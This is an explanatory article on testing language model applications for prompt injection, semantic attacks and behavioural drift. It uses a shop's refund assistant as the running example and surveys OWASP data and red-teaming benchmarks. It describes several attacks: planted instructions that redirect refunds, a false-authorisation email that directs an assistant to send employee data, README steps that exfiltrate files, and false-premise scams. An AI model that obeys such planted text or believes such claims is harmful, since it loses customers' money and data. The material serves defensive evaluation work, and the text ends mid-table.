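# Evaluating language model applications for semantic attacks and behavioural drift in production

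## What are semantic attacks and behavioural drift?

A language model application is a product that a company builds by combining a large language model with instructions, documents, tools, filters and ordinary code. Companies use these products to answer customers, summarise email and write software, and increasingly to take actions such as sending a payment.

Language model applications can fail while everything appears to work. In a semantic attack, someone causes a wrong outcome through the meaning of a text, for instance with a false claim or misleading framing, rather than through malformed syntax or a recognisable command. Behavioural drift is a change over time in how a deployed application responds to comparable inputs, whatever the cause, and it can happen without an attacker.

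### A shop's refund assistant

An online shop that sells kitchen goods might have an assistant that chats with customers, reads the refund policy, looks up orders and can issue refunds of up to $100 on its own. Larger refunds go to a member of staff. The shop refunds a parcel that has not arrived fourteen days after dispatch, unless the courier has proof of delivery. It refunds a broken item if the customer sends a photograph. Refunds always go to the card used for payment. Rules like these, which the application should follow, make up its application policy.

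Suppose a customer tells a shop that a $60 kettle, dispatched three weeks ago, never arrived, and asks for a refund. The shop's code starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which here describe the job, the tone and the rules. It adds the customer's message, then fetches the refund policy and the order record and adds them. It sends all this text to the model endpoint, the network address through which an application sends text to a hosted model and receives its reply. The model often runs on another company's machines.

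The model returns text, which may be a reply to the customer or a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out. In this case, it returns a tool call for a $60 refund. The shop's payment code checks that the sum is within the limit, pays it and returns a confirmation. The confirmation is added to the bundle, and on a second pass the model writes a polite message saying that the money is on its way. Because the assistant chooses and makes tool calls over several steps, it counts as an agent.

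Quite a few people have had a hand in that bundle by now.

| Piece of text | Who controls it | What an outsider can put there |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop's developers | Nothing directly |
| Customer's message | The customer | Anything |
| Refund policy | The shop's staff | Nothing, without access to the page |
| Order record | The shop's database, the customer (delivery note) and the courier (tracking note) | Whatever the customer or the courier typed |
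| Payment confirmation | The shop's payment code | Normally nothing |
| Tool call and reply | The model | Nothing directly, but all the text above influences them |

The model receives all of this as one stream. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of these applications' security weaknesses to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. Model makers try to address this through training. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trains its models to trust system instructions most, then the developer's, then the user's, then whatever the tools return. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only where it does not conflict with a higher-ranked one. Because the ranking is of instructions, it is not obvious where a claim of fact, such as "the kettle never came", fits in it.

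### Injections, jailbreaks, lies and drift

Prompt injection is text from a user or an outside source that makes the model follow instructions the developer did not intend. NIST calls it direct when the user supplies the text and indirect when the text arrives in material the application fetches. A customer attempts a direct injection by typing that the refund rules no longer apply and that the assistant must approve every request. An indirect injection might be a line in the courier's tracking note with an instruction to pay the refund to a different card. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for text that a third party plants, which excludes the customer's typed command. An injection test plants or types such instructions and checks whether they override the developer's or the user's.

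A jailbreak targets the restrictions on what a model will produce. A customer who gets dangerous instructions from a kettle shop's assistant by presenting the request as fiction has jailbroken the model, even though no refund is affected. People disagree about whether jailbreaking is a kind of prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison objected in a January 2024 note, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy had misclassified jailbreaking as prompt injection. The 2025 edition groups jailbreaks and direct injections under direct prompting attacks, though it still describes an attacker who "injects" a jailbreak.

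A semantic attack can also be a plain lie. Suppose a customer whose kettle has arrived writes that it never came and asks for a refund. The assistant is meant to handle refund requests, and the message doesn't tell the model to ignore its instructions. If the courier kept no proof of delivery and the assistant pays, it has followed the developer's rules exactly, but on the basis of a false claim. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes nearly the same situation with a human support agent, who can give refunds and gift cards and has to deal with customers who may be trying to mislead them.

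An attack can be both an injection and a semantic attack. The same article reproduces an email from a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported to OpenAI. The email looks like a friendly office follow-up about restructuring materials, with a short list of tasks, some of them innocent. Further down, the attacker claims that the recipient's assistant has full authorisation to process employee profiles, and tells the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. The instruction to submit the data is an injection, and the false authorisation and talk of compliance make it a semantic attack too because they work through meaning.

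A rough way to distinguish the two is to delete every sentence that gives the assistant an order and check whether the remaining text could still cause the harm. After the deletion, the email no longer specifies where to send the data, so it can't cause the harm, but the lie about the kettle is unchanged and still can.

Behavioural drift, by contrast, is a change over time in how the assistant responds to similar messages. For example, in March it asks every customer with a broken item for a photograph, but by June it pays a third of them without one. Customers still write much the same messages, and nobody at the shop has edited the system prompt. The cause might be a new version of the model, a changed document or something else.

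Drift is a change in the rate of a behaviour, so one odd reply is not drift. These applications vary from run to run anyway. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that identical inputs can produce different outputs because of context, caching or versioning. Let p_t(x) be the probability, at time t, that the assistant pays out on request x. The assistant has drifted between March and June if p_March(x) and p_June(x) differ for the same or a comparable x. If more customers report broken kettles in December while p_t(x) stays the same, the shop's refund bill rises because the requests have changed, and the assistant has not drifted. Drift need not be harmful, so an assistant that starts asking for photographs it used to forget to request has drifted too.

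### A phrase with several meanings

The term "semantic attack" is older than language models, and security writers have never agreed on what it covers. They usually start with Bruce Schneier (2000), who sorted attacks on networks into three waves in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*. Physical attacks target computers, wires and electronics. Syntactic attacks target the operating logic of computers and networks, for example through a flaw in a program. Semantic attacks target the way people assign meaning to content.

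Schneier's example was a hoax from a few weeks earlier. On 25 August 2000, someone used a forged email to tell Internet Wire, a press release service, that the chief executive of Emulex had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. Internet Wire published the claims without checking them, and Emulex's shares fell from $113 to $43 before the hoax was exposed. The computers involved all worked as intended. Schneier added that people with preprogrammed sell orders lost the most. A version of the essay appeared that December in the *Inside Risks* column of Communications of the ACM.

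Schneier credited the three-way division to Martin Libicki, an analyst of information warfare who had been thinking mainly about deceived machines. *The Mesh and the Net* (1994) imagines loan software that adjusts its rules to the business it receives. A fraudster floods the network with fake applicants who all want their loans paid into one obscure bank. The programs adapt to win the business, which gives the bank credibility, and within seconds it holds real assets. A year later, *What Is Information Warfare?* described a system under semantic attack as one that operates, and that people perceive as operating correctly, but that generates answers "at variance with reality". That description fits the refund assistant fairly well. Libicki placed such attacks in the most fictitious category of information warfare because few systems of the kind existed.

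The term's meaning continued to change. Siedzik (2001), in *Semantic Attacks*, used it for attacks that prey on people, with web addresses as the example. *Semantic Hacking and Intelligence and Security Informatics* (2003) tried to clarify the terminology by reserving "semantic" for attacks that mislead software agents and using "cognitive hacking" for attacks on the mind of a computer's user. Under that distinction, the kettle lie is a semantic attack, even though a dishonest customer would tell a human clerk the same thing.

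### Rewordings that change the answer

Research on language models also uses the term "semantic attack" in a narrower sense that involves no lie. In *SECA* (Semantically Equivalent and Coherent Attacks), Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) searched for rewordings that keep a question's meaning but push a model towards a wrong answer. The paper gives the example of "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" and "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" A model that answers the first correctly might fail the second.

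They set this up as an optimisation problem. Let x₀ be the original question, x a rewording and y* a chosen wrong answer. The attacker wants the x that solves

maximise log P(y* | x), subject to: x means the same as x₀, and x is coherent language.

In each round of the search, one language model proposes a batch of rewordings, and the program keeps those that make the wrong answer more probable than the best rewording so far does. A second, stronger model then checks that each remaining rewording means the same as the original. The two must entail each other and have the same correct answer, and the rewording may not add information or drop anything essential. The rewordings that pass are candidates for the starting point of the next round.

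Liang and colleagues ran the method on 347 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam for language models, after discarding any question on which one of the target models did not favour the right option. They reported an attack success rate, which generally means the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal under a stated test. Here it was the share of questions with at least one success in thirty tries. A try counted as a success only if the model chose a wrong option and gave an explanation that was false or misrepresented the question. The rate rose from 64% with the original wording to 81% with the reworded questions for Llama-3-8B, and from 10% to 37% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

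These models are small and now old, and Liang and colleagues left reasoning models, which work through steps before they answer, to future research. They also found that the rewordings almost never changed a question's meaning, but the model that scored this had also filtered the rewordings. When two people judged a sample, one rejected about 23% of the pairs that the model had accepted as equivalent, and the other about 32%. Some of the successful attacks may therefore have come from questions whose meaning had changed.

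In the shop, this type of failure could happen without an attacker. Suppose two honest customers each send a photograph of a broken kettle. The one who writes plainly gets a refund, but the one who writes a long, flowery message does not. The successful rewordings in SECA tended to be longer and more varied in vocabulary than the originals.

*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) uses the phrase in the opposite sense. Its "semantic attacker" keeps the wording as close as possible to the original but changes the meaning, by reversing the central claim, removing a qualifier, turning a correlation into a cause or inventing a specific detail. Cutting "unless the courier has proof of delivery" from the shop's refund policy would be an example. Liang and colleagues exclude such changes by definition. They call the change from 24 = 2p to 24 = 3p a "meaning shift", and they don't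 count a different answer to a different question as a failure.

So a success rate for "semantic attacks" means little unless we know which kind the researchers tested. In the broad sense, a semantic attack works through what a text means, which covers both the customer's lie and the doctored policy. SECA's rewordings are a borderline case because the phrasing causes the harm while the meaning is supposed to stay the same.

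### The testers' vocabulary

Software testers devised their established methods for ordinary code, and how well these carry over to attacks in plain English is a separate question. Static analysis examines code without running it, and might find that the shop's payment code doesn't check the $100 limit. Dynamic scanning probes a running application from outside, typically with known attack patterns, such as database commands entered in the order number field. Fuzzing feeds a program many random or mutated inputs and watches for crashes and other signs of trouble. In penetration testing, a skilled person tries to break in with the owner's permission, combining weaknesses as a real intruder would.

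All testing needs a test oracle, a rule or procedure that decides whether a test passed. For ordinary code, the oracle often just compares the expected result with the actual one. Ma and colleagues divide a language model application into a shell of ordinary code, a layer that assembles the prompt, and the model itself, and they argue that behaviour gets less predictable at each step inward. The shop can write an exact oracle for its payment code, where a test fails if more than $100 leaves without a member of staff approving it. An exact comparison is little use for the assistant's replies, because many different wordings would be acceptable.

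A common substitute is a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Liang and colleagues used one to decide whether an explanation was false or unfaithful to the question. A judge can also be wrong, and Ma and colleagues advise developers to monitor its consistency and possible bias.

A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. For the shop, this would be the share of honest customers with lost parcels whom the software treats as cheats. A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that developers run again after every change. The shop's suite might consist of two hundred old refund requests for which the staff have already agreed on the right outcome.

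## Why is testing for prompt injection not enough?

To test the refund assistant for prompt injection, a tester might set up a fake order for a $60 kettle and, in the courier's tracking note, write an instruction to pay the refund to a different card. A pretend customer asks for a refund, the assistant handles the request as usual, and a few lines of ordinary code check which card the tool call names. The assistant fails if the card is the attacker's. The tester repeats this with other instructions in other places and counts the failures.

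This is a good test with an exact pass criterion, and the shop should run it. But it only shows whether the assistant followed instructions it should have ignored, whereas the shop needs to know whether the assistant will pay money it shouldn't or refuse to pay money the shop owes. The test misses unprovoked errors and payments that someone obtained with a false claim. Its result also applies only to the version tested, which may not be the version customers use next month.

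### Wrong payments without a foreign instruction

Suppose the tester replaces the planted instruction with the lie about the kettle, again with no proof of delivery. The assistant pays $60 to the original card, so the check on the card number passes.

The tester could write a stricter oracle that fails the assistant whenever it refunds a kettle that arrived. That's easy in a test, where the tester decides whether the kettle arrived, but it would fail the assistant for paying a refund that the shop's policy required. A model that refused these refunds would also refuse honest customers whose orders look exactly the same. The shop can ask the courier to collect signatures or accept the loss, but it can't fix the problem by changing the model.

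The assistant should resist other lies too. Suppose the courier does have proof of delivery, but the customer writes that the driver has since admitted scanning the wrong parcel, and nothing in the order record supports this. If the assistant pays the refund, it has broken the application policy because of an unsupported claim, even though the message contains no instruction except a request for a refund, which the assistant is there to handle.

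| What happens | Did the assistant follow a foreign instruction? | Did it break the application policy? |
|---|---|---|
| A planted note names another card, and the assistant pays it | Yes | Yes |
| A planted note asks for the courier's slogan at the end of the reply, and the assistant adds it | Yes | No |
| A customer lies about a kettle that arrived, and the courier has no proof | No | No, but the shop loses $60 |
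| A customer falsely claims that the courier's proof is mistaken, and the assistant pays | No | Yes |
| The assistant counts the fourteen days from the wrong date and pays too early | No | Yes |

To catch the false claim about the courier, the tester needs an oracle for the policy itself. For example, a test could fail whenever the order record contains proof of delivery and the assistant still issues a refund for a missing parcel. This test is as exact as the check on the card number, and it works however the customer persuaded the assistant. Other rules are harder to turn into code. For instance, a person or a model judge would have to decide whether a photograph really shows a broken kettle.

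### Errors that nobody provoked

The last row of the table involves no attack. An honest customer ordered a kettle sixteen days ago and the shop dispatched it nine days ago, but the assistant counts from the order date and wrongly refuses a refund. It could also invent a rule that refunds require the original packaging. The customer gives up, and because the assistant never made a tool call, the shop's payment records don't show the mistake.

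An attack-only suite contains no requests like these, so adding more attacks doesn't help. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks security risks, lists such errors under "misinformation", separately from prompt injection, in its Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the category covers wrong, incomplete or unsupported output that is credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an agent's action. The security company Invicti gives an example in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). A developer asks an assistant to review some code and file reports on anything broken. The assistant invents a critical vulnerability, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

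Operators may get little warning of such errors. RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026) points out that most monitoring checks for crashes, retries and malformed output. But a model that has acted on a poisoned instruction or miscounted fourteen days gives a fluent and confident answer.

### Results that go out of date

A test in March estimates how the assistant behaved in March. By June, the model's provider may have released a new version, or the shop's developers may have added a tool. A small edit to a document can also change the assistant's behaviour. Suppose the staff add an internal note to the refund policy page that allows colleagues to waive the photograph for regular customers. The assistant fetches that page with every request, so it starts to waive photographs too.

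The shop should rerun its injection tests in June, because the new version may be easier or harder to hijack. But if no test involves a photograph, the rerun won't reveal the new behaviour. To catch it, the shop would need ordinary refund requests in its regression suite, with outcomes the staff have agreed on. It should also record the model version, system prompt, documents and tools behind each result, so that people can later tell which configuration of the assistant produced it.

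### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the tester runs 300 injection tests and the assistant passes all of them. Let p be the probability that it fails a test drawn at random from the same pool. If the tests are independent, the probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

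(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if an assistant passes all 300 tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/300, or 1% (the exact calculation gives 0.99%). The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. An assistant that fails one test in 200 on average would still pass all 300 about 22% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

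Even the 1% upper bound depends on assumptions that are easy to break. Testers often write a few templates and vary the details. If the 300 tests come from ten templates, and all the variants of a template pass or fail together, the shop effectively has ten tests, and the bound rises to 26%. If a model judge grades the tests and detects only 80% of failures, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.25%. And if the developers kept adjusting the system prompt until these 300 tests passed, the tests are no longer a fair sample, and the developers need new ones.

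The larger problem is that attackers don't draw their messages at random from the tester's pool. If one wording in a thousand works every time and the rest never work, the average failure rate is 0.1%, and 300 random tests have about a 74% chance of missing the bad wording. An attacker who finds it succeeds on every attempt. If p(x) is the probability that input x causes a failure, the tests bound the average of p(x) over the tester's inputs, while the attacker looks for the x with the highest p(x). SECA's automated search for rewordings is one example.

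An attacker with no special skill can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. A shop with a public chat window should probably assume that someone will make a hundred attempts.

The bound also covers only the failures that the tests check for. A shop that passes 300 injection tests can't conclude that at most 1% of its refunds are wrong. It also has no estimate of the rate of false claims about couriers or miscounted days.

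### What OWASP's incident data adds

A team with limited time might reasonably test for prompt injection and little else if injection were by far the most common way for these applications to go wrong. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list offers some evidence on whether it is, because the project for the first time compared its experts' votes with a record of incidents.

The project collected 7,714 incidents from three public databases of software vulnerabilities (CVE, GitHub's security advisories and OSV) and from AIAAIC, a database of harms involving AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. According to Invicti, the vote determined three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents one-quarter.

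Practitioners voted prompt injection first, and it topped the final list. It came twelfth in the incident record, so incident counts alone would have left it out of the top ten. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top of the incident record, a difference Invicti calls the widest gap in the list. It finished seventh, up from ninth in the previous edition. The errors that injection tests miss appear to be a common cause of recorded incidents.

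Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation for the low injection count: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". RockCyber, whose author was involved in the comparison, instead attributes the low count to how CVE records work. People file one when a specific product has a specific flaw at a specific version, but an injection often has no version number or patch, and often no vendor who agrees that anything is broken.

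Both explanations are plausible, but they imply quite different things about how often attacks succeed. The number of recorded incidents is a product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share of successes that someone records.

Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts. If strong defences let only 1% succeed and half of those are recorded in an incident database, the database holds 50 incidents. It also holds 50 if half of the attempts succeed but only 1% of those are recorded, even though there were 5,000 successful attacks instead of 100. Low counts alone therefore can't support Invicti's claim that they "mean the defenses are working".

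The ranking also depends heavily on which records researchers use and how they label them. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026. They labelled a random sample of 100 by hand, using the categories from OWASP's 2025 list. Prompt injection came third with 18 advisories, behind supply chain problems with 44 and excessive agency with 20, and misinformation appeared in none. Excessive agency means that a model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires.

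GitHub's advisories are one of OWASP's sources, yet injection is much more prominent here. This may be partly because Shifat and colleagues allowed several labels per advisory. Ten of the 18 injection cases also involved excessive agency, and a scheme with one label per incident could have filed many of them elsewhere. The absence of misinformation is easier to explain, because an advisory describes a flaw in a software package and a confident wrong answer usually isn't one. Shifat and colleagues suggest that the zero count may reflect how people report problems. OWASP's high count for misinformation therefore probably comes mostly from the database of AI harms, which has different rules for what to include.

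Steve Wilson, co-founder of OWASP's project, explained to ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to read the records. Its counts therefore also depend on how accurate those classifiers are. MIT's incident tracker has a similar problem, and its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a check that compared labels from eight language models with labels that human raters had agreed on.

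The vote has its own weaknesses. OWASP announced that hundreds of experts contributed to the 2026 edition, but according to RockCyber, the survey behind the expert ranking covered roughly 29 practitioners. RockCyber also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.20 for agreement between the survey and the incident record, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings may agree moderately or no better than chance.

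Incident data can show that a type of failure happens in real products, and that it has happened at least as often as recorded. It can't give the probability that a particular application will fail, because nobody knows how many requests went right. A low count also doesn't mean that a failure is rare. If a customer lies about a kettle and the shop pays out $60, the shop will most likely write off the loss, and no database will contain the case.

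OWASP's main practical advice, which doesn't depend on the ranking, is to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions and to limit what the model can then do. In OWASP's announcement, Wilson recommends "enforceable controls around what these systems can access, decide and do". For the shop, this could mean payment code that rejects any card except the original one, so a planted card number is useless even if the model tries to use it. Such controls help less against lies, since a false claim for $60 is within the $100 limit and goes to the original card. A cap on refunds per customer would at least stop the same person from making such claims every week.

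### Does "prompt injection" already include semantic attacks?

Someone who knows OWASP's list could object that this argument rests on a narrow definition of prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the 2026 edition, prompt injection occurs when input from a legitimate user or an attacker "alters the model's behavior in ways the application developer did not intend". The false claim about the courier fits that definition because the customer's message changed what the assistant did, and the developers didn't intend it to pay when proof of delivery exists. On this definition, a test for prompt injection should include false claims, and a test that omits them is incomplete.

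If a company tests everything that falls under OWASP's broad definition of injection, its tests will cover many semantic attacks. But testers tend to build suites from examples, and OWASP's examples are much narrower than its definition. In an older version of OWASP's *LLM01* entry, a job applicant uploads a résumé that contains an injection, and the model recommends the applicant despite what the résumé shows. In another example, an attacker asks a model to disregard its previous instructions and repeat its system prompt. The 2026 entry, as quoted in a Japanese column by NTT Data Intellilink (2026), adds an example in which an attacker plants text in a support ticket or feedback form, and the text makes another user's model act with that user's greater permissions.

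A tester who works from the résumé example will probably hide commands in résumés. An applicant could win the same recommendation by inventing a degree instead, and those tests wouldn't cover that. These examples suggest that a company can follow the published guidance and still never test for plain lies, though they don't prove that most companies test this narrowly.

The broad definition also leaves the other two gaps open. OWASP lists misinformation separately from prompt injection, so an injection suite would normally miss an assistant that miscounts the days for an honest customer. A test run in March also can't detect later changes in the assistant's behaviour, however broadly the tester defines injection.

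A company can check its own test suite without settling the definition of prompt injection. It can delete the instructions to the model from each case and see whether the remaining text could still cause harm. If none of the 300 cases could, the suite contains no attack that works through a false claim alone. The shop could then add some, such as the customer who falsely says the driver scanned the wrong parcel, and grade them on whether the model follows the refund policy instead of whether it reveals the card number.

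## How often do attacks through meaning succeed?

Success rates vary widely with the model and the test. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models with simulated scams. The scams succeeded 17% of the time against the most resistant model in Chinese and 94% of the time against the least resistant model in English. Against GPT-5.4, they succeeded 18% of the time in Chinese and 43% in English. Such rates come from laboratory tests. Evidence from live products is mostly individual cases, which show that an attack can work but not how often.

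### Customer service in a simulator

Several of these experiments build on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer service simulator with 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. The agent gets a written policy and tools that read or change a database of orders or bookings. A second language model plays the customer from a brief that the agent can't see. One brief describes a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, the customer will choose whichever saves more money.

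Yao and colleagues wrote each brief so that the policy allows exactly one outcome, which let them record in advance what the database should contain when the conversation ends. A program compares the actual database with this record and checks that the agent told the customer any figures the task requires. The agent passes only if both checks succeed, however it worded its replies. These checks can miss some policy violations. For example, an agent that processes a return without first asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy but still passes, because the final database is correct.

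Agents made many mistakes even though the simulated customers were honest. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of 2024, completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. These scores are dated, but later researchers had to account for such mistakes when they studied attacks. If an agent often fails without an attack, a wrong outcome during one doesn't prove that the attack worked.

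### Attackers who have read the policy

Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, replaced the honest customer with a dishonest one who wants something the policy forbids. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the specific forbidden action. For example, if the customer tries to cancel a ticket that can't be cancelled and the agent makes a different mistake with the booking, the attack counts as a failure.

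To find suitable airline tasks, they ran an agent without any policy and looked for actions that a rule-following agent wouldn't take. They checked these actions by hand and kept 20 tasks. For the shop, they added a rule that the agent must authenticate customers before any sensitive action, which gave them 30 more tasks.

The attacking system, CRAFT, uses four language model agents. One reads the company's policy and picks out the rules that would block the customer's request. Another plans a false premise, a third lists true facts that the customer should avoid mentioning, and a fourth conducts the conversation. For example, a customer whose ticket isn't eligible for cancellation might claim to have bought insurance and not mention the cheap fare. The attack relies on the company's agent not checking whether this is true. It is closer to the false claim about the courier's proof of delivery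 than to the lie about the kettle, which the shop's assistant couldn't check.

Nakash and colleagues compared CRAFT with more generic attacks on the airline tasks, running each task four times. They used GPT-4o as both the attacker and the agent.

| Attacker's method | Success rate per attempt | Tasks with at least one success in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70% | 85% |
| Emotional manipulation | 50% | 65% |
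| Direct prompt injection | 47.5% | 70% |
| Insistent repetition | 47.5% | 65% |
| Forbidden request with no special strategy | 42.5% | 60% |
| "Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak | 35% | 50% |

The baseline, a request with no special strategy, succeeded so often that well over half of CRAFT's 70% might have happened without any clever deception. The injection added only five percentage points to the baseline, which is four conversations out of 80, and the jailbreak did worse than simply asking. Someone who tested this agent with a standard jailbreak would have badly underestimated what a customer who knew the rules could get.

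Nakash and colleagues also removed parts of CRAFT to see which mattered. The success rate fell to 55% without the part that reads the policy and to 47% without the part that invents the false premise. Removing the advice on what to hide made little difference. Most of CRAFT's advantage therefore seems to come from the false premise, especially one that fits the policy.

Success rates were much lower in the shop tests. CRAFT succeeded in 2.5% of attempts against GPT-4o (three out of 120), although it reached 32% against Qwen2.5-70B. One likely reason is that "authenticate the customer first" is a simpler rule than an airline's conditions on fares and insurance.

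### A hundred scripts, one reply each

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested a wider range of services in less depth. Its benchmark has 100 attack scripts across ten services, including a bank, a hotel and a patient portal. The attacker sends one message, and the model replies once, without tools. Two model judges score the reply from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counts as a successful attack.

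After adjusting for differences between services and between judges, Zhang estimated these success rates:

| Model | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% |

The attacks' success rate depended more on the service than on the model. They succeeded about 56% of the time against the airline assistant and about 2% against the second-hand marketplace.

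These rates are fairly weak evidence about semantic attacks, because many of the scripts are injections that hide an instruction in encoded text, split it into fragments or tell the model to forget its rules. The group closest to semantic attacks is what Zhang calls role play, in which the sender often claims a senior position. It succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the split instructions.

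The definition of success is also loose. The rubric gives 4 points to an assistant that agrees to a request but admits it has no access to the data, so some successes would have cost the company nothing. The airline assistant's system prompt tells it to follow all airline policies but lists no fare or refund rules. The benchmark measures how readily a model agrees to a suspicious request, which is useful for a first screening, but it can't show how often an agent with a real policy and tools would pay out.

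### Harmful steps in ordinary documentation

*You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks placed in documents, whereas in the experiments so far the attacker talks to the agent. Kao and colleagues collected 500 README files, which explain how to install software, and added a step that would send a private file to an outside server. Then they asked an agent to install the software. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and could use a terminal, read files and reach the internet. They counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached the outside server.

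The attack succeeded in up to 85% of trials, with similar results across programming languages and positions in the file. A direct command worked better than a polite suggestion because the agent tended to skip steps that looked optional. The agent obeyed an added step telling it to copy the file to a server in six of seven trials, but obeyed one telling it to email the file to someone in only one of seven. The difference is large, though the exact rates are uncertain with so few trials.

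Kao and colleagues call this weakness the "semantic-safety gap". The agent readily carries out instructions that fit its task, but it is much worse at recognising that they cause harm. The attack is an injection, because deleting the added instruction removes the harm. It is also a semantic attack, because the instruction disguises theft as a routine installation step. A tester who only plants commands to ignore previous instructions would miss this attack.

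To check that the added steps looked ordinary, Kao and colleagues asked 15 people with technical backgrounds to review README files for clarity. None identified an added step as suspicious, but this doesn't show that a security reviewer would have missed the steps.

The study also tested four other models in a simulation, where 46% to 79% of trials ended with the model calling a function that would have leaked data. This measure is looser than counting actual leaks, because the application can still block the transfer. In a trial with another agent, OpenDevin, the model found the private file and issued the correct command to copy it, but the agent's sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, so the file never left.

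All the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so the 85% describes an older generation of agents.

### What one reported case can show

According to OpenAI, the email attack on ChatGPT described earlier, which used a false claim of authorisation, worked in 50% of tests with a particular user prompt. The prompt asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about the user's new employee process.

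This shows that the attack could work on a widely used product, but not that half of such emails would succeed. OpenAI doesn't say how many tests it ran, so we can't tell how precise the figure is. Five successes in ten tests would give a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 81%, while 50 in 100 would give one of about 40% to 60%.

The user prompt also suited the attack unusually well, because the email was about employee records and the user asked ChatGPT to read everything on that subject. A user who only wanted a list of the day's meetings might have been much safer. Finally, people report attacks that work, so a published case is a poor guide to the average attempt. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, but it doesn't give a rate.

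Other field evidence has the same limitation. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire spent a few weekends testing companies' customer service chatbots and earned over $50,000 in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. In one type of attack, he forged a sender's address so that the chatbot took him for a genuine customer. He combined this with a typed instruction, and the chatbot sent what amounted to a phishing email from the company's own address.

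The bounties suggest that several companies accepted the flaws as real. But Heaton doesn't say how many chatbots De Ceukelaire tried or how many attempts failed, so a success rate can't be calculated. De Ceukelaire's attack also combined a false identity with an injection, so the case doesn't show how far the false identity would have got him on its own.

### Results on models from 2026

Three studies from the second half of 2026 tested newer models. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a retail benchmark, is the closest to the kettle shop. Its simulated customer can't see the policy, the system prompt or the tools. The customer has a plausible story, a hidden goal that the policy explicitly forbids and a list of tactics, such as urgency or a claim that another employee has already approved the request. If the agent refuses, the customer changes tactics and tries again.

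| Model | Failure rate with a plain attacker | With a story and tactics | After a friendly first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 28% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 36% | 51% |

In the last column, the customer makes an unrelated, legitimate request before the attack. For example, the customer might name a registered person to collect an order, then ask for a gift card balance to go to a new email address. The failure rate rose for every model that Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested. They sent the full policy again just before the attack to see whether the agent had lost track of it, but this barely changed the result for the two models they tried. They attribute the rise to trust built by the earlier success.

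These failure rates probably overstate how often the attacker got something the policy forbids, because they also count wrongful refusals. After the tactics run out, the customer asks for something the policy allows, and an agent that refuses it fails the test. This is a sensible rule for a shop that wants to serve its customers. The 153 attacks behind the middle column are also less varied than they look, because they are 17 stories, each repeated with nine sets of names and orders.

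He et al. tested personal assistants that can spend their owner's money. The attacker poses as a relative, colleague or official and gradually asks for larger payments or for passwords. Logs from the simulated apps show whether any money or credentials were lost. On the 160 Chinese tasks, the scams succeeded 16.9% of the time against GPT-6, 18.1% against GPT-5.4 and 35.0% against Claude Opus 4.6. The gap between GPT-6 and GPT-5.4 is only two tasks. Several other models did far worse, including DeepSeek-v4 at 75%.

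In half of the tasks, the models couldn't check the lie because they either couldn't contact anyone or reached an accomplice who vouched for the story. Across all the tasks, they verified only about 14.5% of the claims they had reason to check.

He and colleagues then repeated the Chinese tasks with an explicit prompt injection added to the attacker's messages.

| Model | Scam alone | Scam with an injection |
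|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
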